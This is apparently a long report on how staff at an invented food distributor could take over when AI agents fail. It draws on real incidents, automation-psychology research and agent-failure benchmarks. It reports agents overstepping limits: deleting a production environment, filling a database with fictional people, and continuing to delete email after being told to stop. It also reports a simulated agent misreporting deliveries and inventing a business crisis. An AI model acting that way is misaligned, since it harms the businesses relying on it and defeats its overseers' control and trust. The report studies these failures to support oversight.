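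Lemkin also found that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Invented records can be harder to spot than deleted ones, because a clerk will notice an empty screen but may not notice 20 false orders among the day's 320. If every order links to the customer's email or to a note of the phone call, staff can set aside any order that has neither. An agent could also invent the note, so the original email is better evidence.

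Replit's chief executive said the company had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones. The company also improved its restore function and was working on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change live code.

### Two disputed failures at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a service that lets Amazon's cloud customers examine their costs was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people who said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

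Amazon disputes the cause and blames a misconfigured access role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or a person working by hand. It also says that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it.

In both accounts, the engineer had broader access than intended, and Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that the agent chose to delete the environment. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools received the same permissions as the people using them, and that the change didn't need a second person's approval, as it normally would. Amazon has since made such reviews mandatory. The dispute is mostly about whether to blame the agent or the access it had, which matters less to someone trying to restore the service.

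Sharing a login can also make the records harder to use. If the distributor's agent works through a dispatcher's login, the log may show her name beside the agent's changes as well as her own. If the firm later stops trusting the agent, nobody can tell which entries to check. Each agent needs its own account, even if it does the same job as the dispatcher.

Amazon's shopping site also had four serious failures in one week in March 2026, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon says that only one involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg relays reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer series of incidents, and that someone removed that reference before a meeting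 about them.

Even if Amazon's version is right, a firm that uses agents to look up its runbook risks following outdated instructions. A person who opens an old page can often tell it's old because it names a manager who left or a haulier the firm no longer uses, but an agent's summary may leave out these clues. The runbook should show when someone last checked each page, and staff should read the page itself before doing anything they can't reverse.

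### A collection of 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University looked for recurring problems, which a few well-known failures can't reveal, in two public repositories of AI incidents. They searched 3,754 records using product names, an "agentic" tag and words in titles. After removing duplicates and checking the remaining cases against their sources, they had 695 incidents in which an agent's dealings with people went wrong.

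The 12 types of failure came from describing 200 of the incidents and revising the categories over more than 16 rounds. Two researchers then independently classified 139 incidents. Their agreement on the types ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An incident could belong to several types. Five of the types are relevant to people taking over after a failure.

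| Type of failure | Meaning | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected failure | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People saw the problem but had no chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to stop the agent or give the work to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
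| Limited visibility | Users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 |

Wang and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and a car's driver-assistance system. The 242 high-autonomy incidents, in which the agent led the work, are therefore more relevant to logistics. They warn that the counts cover only what people reported and don't measure how often agents fail.

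The count of undetected failures is almost certainly too low, since the news can't report errors that nobody notices or wrong stock figures that a warehouse worker quietly corrects. The repositories rely on press reports, which probably favour severe cases, consumer products and English-speaking countries. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

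Neither repository records how much the agent did after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve the action, or whether people could undo it. People planning for a takeover would also want to know how long it took to rebuild the records, what was used to rebuild them, and how many errors remained. Press reports seldom cover this, partly because journalists write soon after the damage. The Cybersecurity News article, filed in one of the repositories, describes PocketOS rebuilding its bookings by hand, with weeks of work ahead. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, a day after Crane announced that the data were back, but still describes significant data loss. A researcher who relied on either would think that PocketOS had lost its data for good.

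### Stopping an agent and its queue

In one of the 42 failed interventions, according to Wang and colleagues, an Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians to customers "despite staff attempts to stop it". The only report behind this case, AI Incident Database's *A Lesson Worth $11 Million* (2020), gives a somewhat different account. The company introduced the bot in 2018 to handle every network fault. After some checks, the bot would fix the fault remotely, send a technician or pass the case to a person, but it sent far too many technicians.

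The company couldn't switch off just part of the bot, and it couldn't switch off the whole bot because it had already let go the people who would have had to handle every fault by hand. It therefore kept the bot running during a repair project that lasted more than a year, at a cost of about $11 million. This account comes from one person who claims to have seen it happen and doesn't name the company, and the bot was simpler than today's agents.

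A partial stop would have helped. Suppose the distributor's agents start making mistakes with substitute products, which affect 10 of the 40 orders an hour. Staff can handle 15 an hour, so they could take over all 10 and leave the other 30 to the agents. If the distributor can only stop all the agents, 25 orders an hour will go unhandled. It has to build the switch for a partial stop beforehand, and it still needs some evidence that the other 30 orders are sound.

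Agents sometimes carry on after being told to stop. Wang and colleagues describe a director at Meta whose agent began deleting her email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 messages. Because an agent may not obey a typed instruction, staff need a switch that cuts off its access whatever it does.

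Cutting off the agent may still leave its earlier instructions waiting in other systems. In another case in the study, an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency-trading agent and used false instructions to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 had been taken.

The distributor could have the same problem without an attacker. At 3 p.m. an agent might write 12 purchase orders for the email system to send at 6 p.m. If staff switch the agent off at 3:15, the email system will still send them. The emergency stop therefore also has to hold outgoing messages in the order, email and booking systems. Deleting all the orders would be a mistake, because one may be for milk needed the next day. At four minutes each, a buyer could check all 12 in 48 minutes and release the good ones, provided the list shows each supplier's deadline. For requests that have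 already left the firm, the buyer would need to consult the intent records and phone the recipients.

### Agents that run small shops

Trials in which agents run a small business are useful because someone else can check what was really in stock. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage the stock and set prices for a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that the agent lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and for a while claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

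In a second phase, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, The Decoder reports. Anthropic had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and a supervising agent at the same time, so, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out, nobody can say which of them helped. Wang and colleagues describe a separate three-week trial in which customers persuaded a Claude agent to cut its prices to zero and buy a live fish, and the business went broke. Someone taking over that shop would have needed the customer conversations as well as the price list to tell whether a price of zero was a typing error or something the agent had promised a customer.

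The clearest example of an agent's records not matching the actual stock comes from a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). In one run, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treated orders as delivered before they had arrived. It then told a second agent to stock the vending machine with the missing goods, which produced errors. The model searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent emails warning of a critical business failure, and announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model called them unauthorised.

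This all happened within about 18 simulated days, and the same model managed the machine well in its best run. A person who took over and relied on the agent's emails would have looked for a broken system and perhaps stopped ordering. The only thing wrong at the start was that the goods hadn't arrived yet, which the supplier's delivery date or a look inside the machine would have shown. The distributor's stock record should list "ordered", "due" and "received" goods separately, and an agent shouldn't be able to mark goods as received without a scan or a signed delivery note.

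Models have improved since then, and according to IntuitionLabs some now build up substantial wealth over a simulated year in Vending-Bench. Agents still struggle with harder tests. *AutoVend* (October 2026) has agents run a network of vending machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five did worse than a program that followed fixed stock-control rules.

This is mildly encouraging for manual work, because people can follow simple stock rules too. An instruction to order 60 cases of cheddar whenever fewer than 50 are free would fit on a card beside the shelf. Rules like this would work poorly before a holiday, and a person couldn't apply them to thousands of products as quickly as a program can. But they would keep the most important goods coming, and staff could start using them as soon as they had counted the shelf and asked the supplier what was already on its way.

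## Experiments on people who take over from automation

A clerk can reorder cheddar from a card on the shelf, but someone also has to notice that the agents have gone wrong, work out what is happening, and make decisions that no card covers. Psychologists have studied people in this position for decades, mostly in control rooms, cockpits and laboratories. People who only supervise a system tend to lose track of what it is doing, and may eventually lose the skill to do its work. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. If it is as serious in logistics as in some of the experiments, staff could be slow and make mistakes even with excellent records to work from.

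### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem of taking over from automation in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches and has to take over when something unusual happens. The operator then needs more skill than usual, but has had less practice.

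Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. A once-skilled operator who has spent years watching automation run the process may overshoot too. A buyer at the invented distributor could overshoot with stock. She sees cheddar is low and orders 200 cases, forgetting that 100 are on the way. When the cold store overflows, she cancels next week's delivery and runs short again.

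Knowledge fades similarly, because people recall best what they use often. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on their years of manual work, but their successors can't. The dock workers at Nagoya who remembered the port before computers were in that first group.

The operator also needs a picture of the current situation. According to Bainbridge, this consists more of conclusions drawn from raw readings, such as what will need attention next, than of the readings themselves. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A dispatcher taking over will fall behind on new orders if they spend that long reading, but may choose the wrong orders if they start at once.

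Closer supervision is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cites experiments in which, after about half an hour, even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. In the Flowr supermarket design, the manager who approves every purchase order could start approving them just as inattentively. Bainbridge also doubts that written procedures are enough, because nobody can foresee every failure. She finds it ironic "to train operators in following instructions" and then count on their intelligence in an emergency.

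Her paper presents little data of its own, but a later review supports its argument. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and adds that newcomers may never learn the job they supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns about agents that do the routine work and leave people the difficult cases. Choco's Autopilot mode divides restaurant orders this way, so a clerk who sees only the unusual orders may not know what a normal one looks like.

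### Laboratory tests

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had students do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and then made the program fail. The students then took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. Students who had kept more control over the task lost less of that understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this loss most likely occurred because people process information less actively when a machine makes the decisions.

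Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and checked how closely that order matched the order of people's results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if every increase in automation went with a higher result, −1 if every increase went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no consistent pattern.

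| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For Endsley and Kiris's study alone, the correlation after the breakdown was −0.84. Because the method uses only ranks, these numbers show how consistently performance fell, not how far, so they can't be used to predict whether the distributor's staff would handle 15 orders an hour or ten.

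The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The second figure appears to come from only two of the six, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, an agent that lists three hauliers and lets the dispatcher choose would keep her better prepared to take over than one that books the truck itself. She can't choose for 40 orders an hour, but she could choose for orders going to hospitals and schools.

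Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to complex work, because only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, tested how people worked by hand after a breakdown, and it found that more automation had no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator experiment, then unpublished, licensed nuclear plant operators performed equally well at every level of automation, and their awareness improved as more of the procedure was automated.

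Onnasch and colleagues found no difference between professionals and students, but they had too few experiments with professionals to rule one out. An experienced dispatcher is more like the controllers, and someone hired last year to watch the agents is more like the students, so the firm should worry more about the new employee, at least until the experienced one has spent a few years only watching.

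### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

An experiment that lasts a few hours can show people losing track of a task, but it is too short to show them forgetting how to do it. The most discussed evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years of experience, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4%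 of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors could have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers had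 no record of how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed.

Another reason for caution is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the tool was on, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. That difference could be chance, but a heavier workload might have lowered the rates both with and without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it is, because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. Replying to critical letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

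A Norwegian trial published in June found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI tool. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
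|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the tool, so they had less reason to depend on it.

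The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once people work without the tool for a while. But if a dispatcher took a month to regain her old standard, that would be too late for the distributor, whose urgent decisions, such as those about the 5 a.m. school run, come in the first few hours.

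The other evidence is weaker. In an informal workshop exercise described in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), researchers asked a couple of radiotherapy planners to make a treatment plan without AI and took the result as a sign of lost skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that beginners, by contrast, did better in later colonoscopies if they had trained with AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and doctors' diagnoses and concluded that nobody yet knows how large or lasting such losses of skill are.

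It is also unclear whether the distributor should expect more or less skill loss than a hospital. The Polish doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves, and the AI only marked spots on a screen. An ordering agent does the whole job, so a clerk gets no practice. But reading a restaurant's email is probably easier to pick up again than spotting a flat growth on a moving image.

### When the AI tool goes down

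A sudden outage comes closer to a takeover, because workers lose the tool without choosing to. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a company that had introduced an AI tool to suggest replies. When the tool failed, workers who had used it were still faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, so they seem to have learned from it.

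This is good evidence that AI doesn't always make people worse at their jobs. However, these workers kept practising because they read every suggestion and decided what to send. The distributor's staff would get the same benefit from an agent that drafts orders for them to check, as GrubMarket's does, but probably not from one that sends orders without review.

Studies of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 gave less consistent results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Many people got round the ban, so the recovery may not mean that programmers had gone back to working without ChatGPT. The same researchers analysed a larger group the next year and found that less experienced programmers had briefly done more and better work during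 the ban, while experienced ones had slowed down on routine tasks.

In both cases people lost an assistant but didn't have to find out what commitments it had made to others, which a dispatcher would have to do first.

Studies of logistics staff are recent and mostly cover work done while the AI is running. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 6,000 Instacart shoppers, who collect groceries for customers. AI guidance improved their productivity and service, and the benefit depended strongly on a shopper's experience. *Augmentation or overwhelm?* (2026) compares the job specifications of supply chain planners at firms such as Amazon and Colgate-Palmolive with those at similar firms that don't use generative AI. Job specifications list what employers ask for, which may differ from what planners can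 do by hand. No published study seems to have tested how planners, dispatchers or warehouse staff cope when AI is taken away.

McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers reacted more strongly to errors in a forecast if they believed it came from AI, even when it performed exactly as well as a conventional one. Staff who have just fixed an agent's mistakes might then override its good decisions as well as its bad ones, and the extra checking would slow the firm's recovery.

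### Handing over in a fixed format

Hospital staff hand over unfinished work at every change of shift, and some hospitals have tested whether a fixed format helps. The best-known format, I-PASS, has five parts: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, what might go wrong and how to respond, and the incoming doctor's summary of what they were told.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied the I-PASS handoff program among junior doctors on children's wards at nine North American hospitals. Nurses gathered possible errors from patients' records, incident reports and the doctors' own reports. Physicians then judged whether each incident was an error and whether it had caused harm, without knowing whether it came from before or after the program was introduced. Across 10,740 admissions, errors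 fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study didn't randomly assign any wards to keep the old method, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the fall. This is less likely because harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same. It would probably have fallen too if the later patients had been healthier or the nurses had searched less thoroughly. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also trained their doctors, observed handovers and ran a publicity campaign. The study can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of these other measures, so a firm that copies only the headings should expect a smaller improvement.

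For the unconfirmed truck in the earlier example, the same five parts might look like this.

| Part of I-PASS | Handover from agent to dispatcher |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent. The 5 a.m. school run has no confirmed truck, and hauliers stop taking bookings at 8 p.m. |
| Patient summary | The usual haulier cancelled at 3:05. The agent asked the backup haulier for one refrigerated truck at 3:10, under request 7731, and has had no reply. |
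| Action list | Dispatcher to call the backup haulier and quote 7731. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | The request may still be in the haulier's queue, so don't book again under a new number. If there is no truck by 7 p.m., tell the logistics manager and warn the schools. |
| Synthesis by receiver | Dispatcher repeats the plan to a colleague, who checks it against the record. |

A database is least likely to contain the information in the fourth row. An order system can show that a booking is unconfirmed, but it usually has no field for what to do if the booking stays unconfirmed. The agent would have to write this down while it was still working and update it whenever something changed.

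The distributor's ten unconfirmed bookings would take 25 minutes to go through, at two and a half minutes each. A backlog of 150 orders would take more than six hours, so this kind of handover is practical only for the exceptions.

The last row differs from the hospital original, in which the outgoing doctor hears the summary and can correct it. The dispatcher's colleague can check that she has read the record properly, but neither of them may know that the record is wrong. If the agent failed because it had confused two customers, the handover could be clear and complete but describe the wrong school. The dispatcher should call the haulier before relying on it.

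### The case for letting old skills go

Some people think preserving skills that machines have replaced is wasteful. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators and autopilots and prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who no longer need to search every frame for growths can pay more attention to whether they have examined the whole bowel and what to do next. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that people and AI are often more capable together, and that the few studies of lost skill conflict with a much larger body of evidence from earlier technologies. The customer-support workers who stayed faster during outages fit this view well.

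Even Bainbridge accepts that people are sometimes the wrong backup. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, she recommends stopping it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is quick enough. A distributor could likewise decide that if its AI agents fail, it will switch to a second set from another supplier or close for the day.

This can work well if the model supplier goes down but the records are sound, because a backup agent could keep up with the orders and staff could not. It works less well when nobody trusts the records, because the backup agent would read the same wrong stock figures, just as the UK's backup air traffic system received the same flight plan as the primary one. Closing for the day also doesn't help with food already on a truck or a hospital that needs its breakfast delivery.

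*AI Debris* (2026) argues that firms often expect human ability to return once they remove an AI system, even though the skilled staff may have left and taken their knowledge with them. The Australian telecoms company with the faulty bot may have had this problem.

The opposing view seems right about routine speed, since the distributor probably doesn't need clerks who can type 40 orders an hour. But it seems wrong about judgement, because the distributor still needs a few people who can tell whether an order makes sense. Van de Sande and colleagues themselves say that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the abilities people need when AI is missing or misleading, and they propose regular work with the AI switched off. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

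### What a record can't supply

Results from cockpits and hospitals probably predict the direction of an effect in logistics better than its size. A pilot may have only seconds to take over, so a slow start can be fatal. The dispatcher has from 3:15 until 8 p.m. to find a truck, and with a good record she has time to catch up. But she takes over hundreds of promises, with some of the facts in other companies' computers, while a pilot takes over one aircraft with instruments that show its height and speed.

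A record can shorten, but not eliminate, the half hour that Bainbridge's operators needed to get a feel for the plant. The dispatcher still has to work out how the facts affect one another, for example that the truck she is about to move is also the only one that can reach the hospital. A record also can't give her the speed that comes from practice. UK air traffic staff had the flight plans in front of them but still entered them far too slowly to keep up.

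What makes someone suspicious may be the hardest thing to write down. If a small café orders 60 cases of cream, the order can have a valid customer number, a price, a delivery date and a confirmed truck, but a clerk who has taken the café's orders for years will call to ask whether it meant six.

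## Tests of whether an agent's record can be understood

Suppose the clerk calls the café and learns that it wanted six cases of cream, not 60. She can correct that order in a minute, but other orders may contain the same mistake, so she also needs to know where the extra zero came from. The café may have mistyped it, the agent may have misread the message, or a checking step may have failed to catch it. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means using the trace of a failed run to find the step that went wrong. They have mostly tested AI models on this task and have seldom tested people.

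### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out the problem of finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. They published Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They asked language models to find it by reading the whole log at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

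Later models did better, but not immediately. Even with numbered steps and clearer instructions, GPT-5 found only about 20% of the faulty steps, according to *DoVer* (2025). By this October, the best published method had reached 52% on the failures of automatically designed systems and 28% on those of a hand-built one, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

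The right answer isn't always clear. Suppose one agent read "6" as "60", and a second agent, whose job was to check quantities, approved the order. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the misreading is the decisive step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the check, because the order could still have been corrected until the second agent approved it. Both answers are reasonable, but blaming the misreading would lead the clerk to recheck every quantity the first agent read, while blaming the check would lead her to recheck every order the second agent approved.

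People also find the work slow. Three experts spent 84.3 hours labelling the Who&When failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. Labelling each trace in *TRAIL* (2025), another collection, took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) still found inconsistencies in the TRAIL labels. For related errors, annotators had sometimes marked the tool's output and sometimes the model's.

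Annotators agree more on whether a run failed than on where it failed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, pairs of annotators in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) scored 0.77 to 0.88 when judging whether an agent had completed its task. Agreement on which step caused a failure was 0.64 in Chen and colleagues' study and 0.73 in *CodeTracer* (2026), whose annotators could see the correct solution. It was 0.54 in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where annotators had to mark every step that contained an error. The tasks and measures differ, so this comparison is rough. If the pattern holds in logistics, the clerk can tell that an order is wrong, which is the more urgent job, more reliably than she can explain the error.

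### Why naming the last step can score 96%

A high score on these tests doesn't always mean that a model has understood the trace. Naagarajan and Streif tried a rule that always names the last step, without reading the trace. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of failures from their own collection, in which agents served simulated airline and shop customers. The rule does much worse elsewhere, scoring 12% on the hand-built part of Who&When.

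The last-step rule works so well because of how the researchers labelled the failures. Most of these agents simply stopped before finishing, often by handing the customer to a person. No particular step had gone wrong, so by convention the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. They also replayed 596 failures to look for a step that had put the correct result out of reach, and found such a step in only 66 of them (11%). On failures with such a step, the rule did little better than guessing.

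This is fairly good news for a takeover, because in the other 89% of failures someone could still have finished the job. That person would have needed a list of what was left to do more than a diagnosis. However, the simulated customers in these tests wait indefinitely, so the tests don't account for real deadlines such as a truck leaving at 5 a.m. The share of failures that can't be recovered also varies a lot. When a different model served telecoms customers, 87% of its failures contained a step that made the right result impossible.

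Failures in which an agent stops early are hard to notice, because the agent's last message reads well and no error appears. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a model's internal activity with that of successful runs. If it flags 10% of good runs and 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of its alerts would be real. The invented distributor, with 320 orders a day, would get about 40 alerts, 10 of them real, and would get no alert for six failed orders. Checking all 40 at four minutes each would take over two and a half hours. A firm that rents its model from a supplier usually can't see this internal activity. Asking another language model to judge whether each run had succeeded was no substitute, because it called 99% of the runs failures, including most of the successful ones.

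### Testing a diagnosis by replay

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids labels by testing whether a diagnosis works. Its benchmark, published in October, simulates the back office of an online retailer, with orders, refunds, support tickets and stock in three warehouses. An agent may have to compensate a customer for late deliveries, apply a product recall or record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps that an office clerk would recognise, such as an outdated policy next to the current one, two customers with the same name, or a dully titled memo that changes the promised delivery dates. A program checks the result, and refunds must be correct to the cent.

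The main test uses 62 failures by small models, each of which failed the same task again in at least two of three further attempts. The average run has 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, and would take a person about 45 minutes to read.

A diagnosing model sees the whole run and knows that it failed, but not why. It names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the simulated business to the moment before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue on its own. It does this five times. Since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any help, the software also runs a placebo, in which it restores the same moment and repeats the agent's original action, again five times. The score is the difference:

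causal repair = share of continuations that succeed after the new action − share that succeed after the original action

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for several late deliveries. It issued the refunds, sent the customer an email at step 43 that left out something the task required, and declared the job finished at step 44. Nine of the 13 models tested chose to replace the email, while others made different changes. For seven of the nine, all five continuations succeeded with the new email, compared with one of five when the agent's own email was sent again. Each of those seven therefore scored 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or +80 points.

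| Change to the run | Successes after the change | Successes after the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up one of the orders at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Raise a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

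The diagnosis in the last row was only one step away from the best answer, but the agent would have done better if the model had not intervened. Similarly, a dispatcher who acts on a plausible but wrong explanation could make a wrong payment when the original problem was only a missing email.

Over all 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, scored +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. There were five failures that no model repaired. Anthropic's models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and one of them gained 15 points when the researchers raised it, so the scores may understate what current models can do. The last-step shortcut didn't help here, as one model scored +45.2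 when free to choose which step to change but only +28.1 when it had to change the last one.

Runs where several things had gone wrong were the hardest. The average score was +13 when the final check found three or more kinds of error, compared with +74 when the agent had left out a refund and the email about it. Part of this gap comes from the rule that a model may change only one action, whereas a person taking over could correct several. When one model was asked twice about the same failures, it chose the same step both times in only 74% of them. A firm that uses a model to explain failures should therefore ask more than once and treat disagreement as a warning.

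This test works only in a simulation, because the distributor can't undo yesterday's truck departures. It measures whether the same agent can finish the task after a correction, but in a takeover a person has to finish it. The software could also test takeovers if a clerk, instead of the agent, continued from the restored state with different versions of the record.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

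Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could step in during a run. Before every action that the agent couldn't undo, such as a refund, an email or a stock adjustment, a supervising model could let the action proceed or replace it. It could replace only one action per run. The researchers mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that were going to succeed, and the model wasn't told which were which.

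Four models took both tests. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points when explaining failures afterwards but +30.6 when supervising the same runs live. The other three showed no reliable difference, so a model's skill at explaining failures is a useful but uncertain guide to its skill at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or look up an order. The agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

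One of the two best supervisors was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download. If the distributor wants a model to watch its agents, it should test candidates on live runs instead of choosing the one that writes the best incident reports. It also has to consider false alarms, since the five supervisors each interrupted between one and eight of the 25 good runs.

### What fuller traces add

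Chen and colleagues recorded 220 failures in full, then removed information to find out which parts of a trace matter. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, includes what each agent saw before it acted and what it produced. In the table, "background" means the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design.

| What the diagnosing model could use | Named the right agent or component | Named the right step |
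|---|---|---|
| Full trace, and the ability to rerun parts of it | 67% | 33% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Trace without the background | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the rise from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement. That is correct as a relative gain, but the model still named the wrong step in seven out of ten failures. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the scores. Losing the inputs lowered the scores most, and adding reruns to a full trace raised them only a little.

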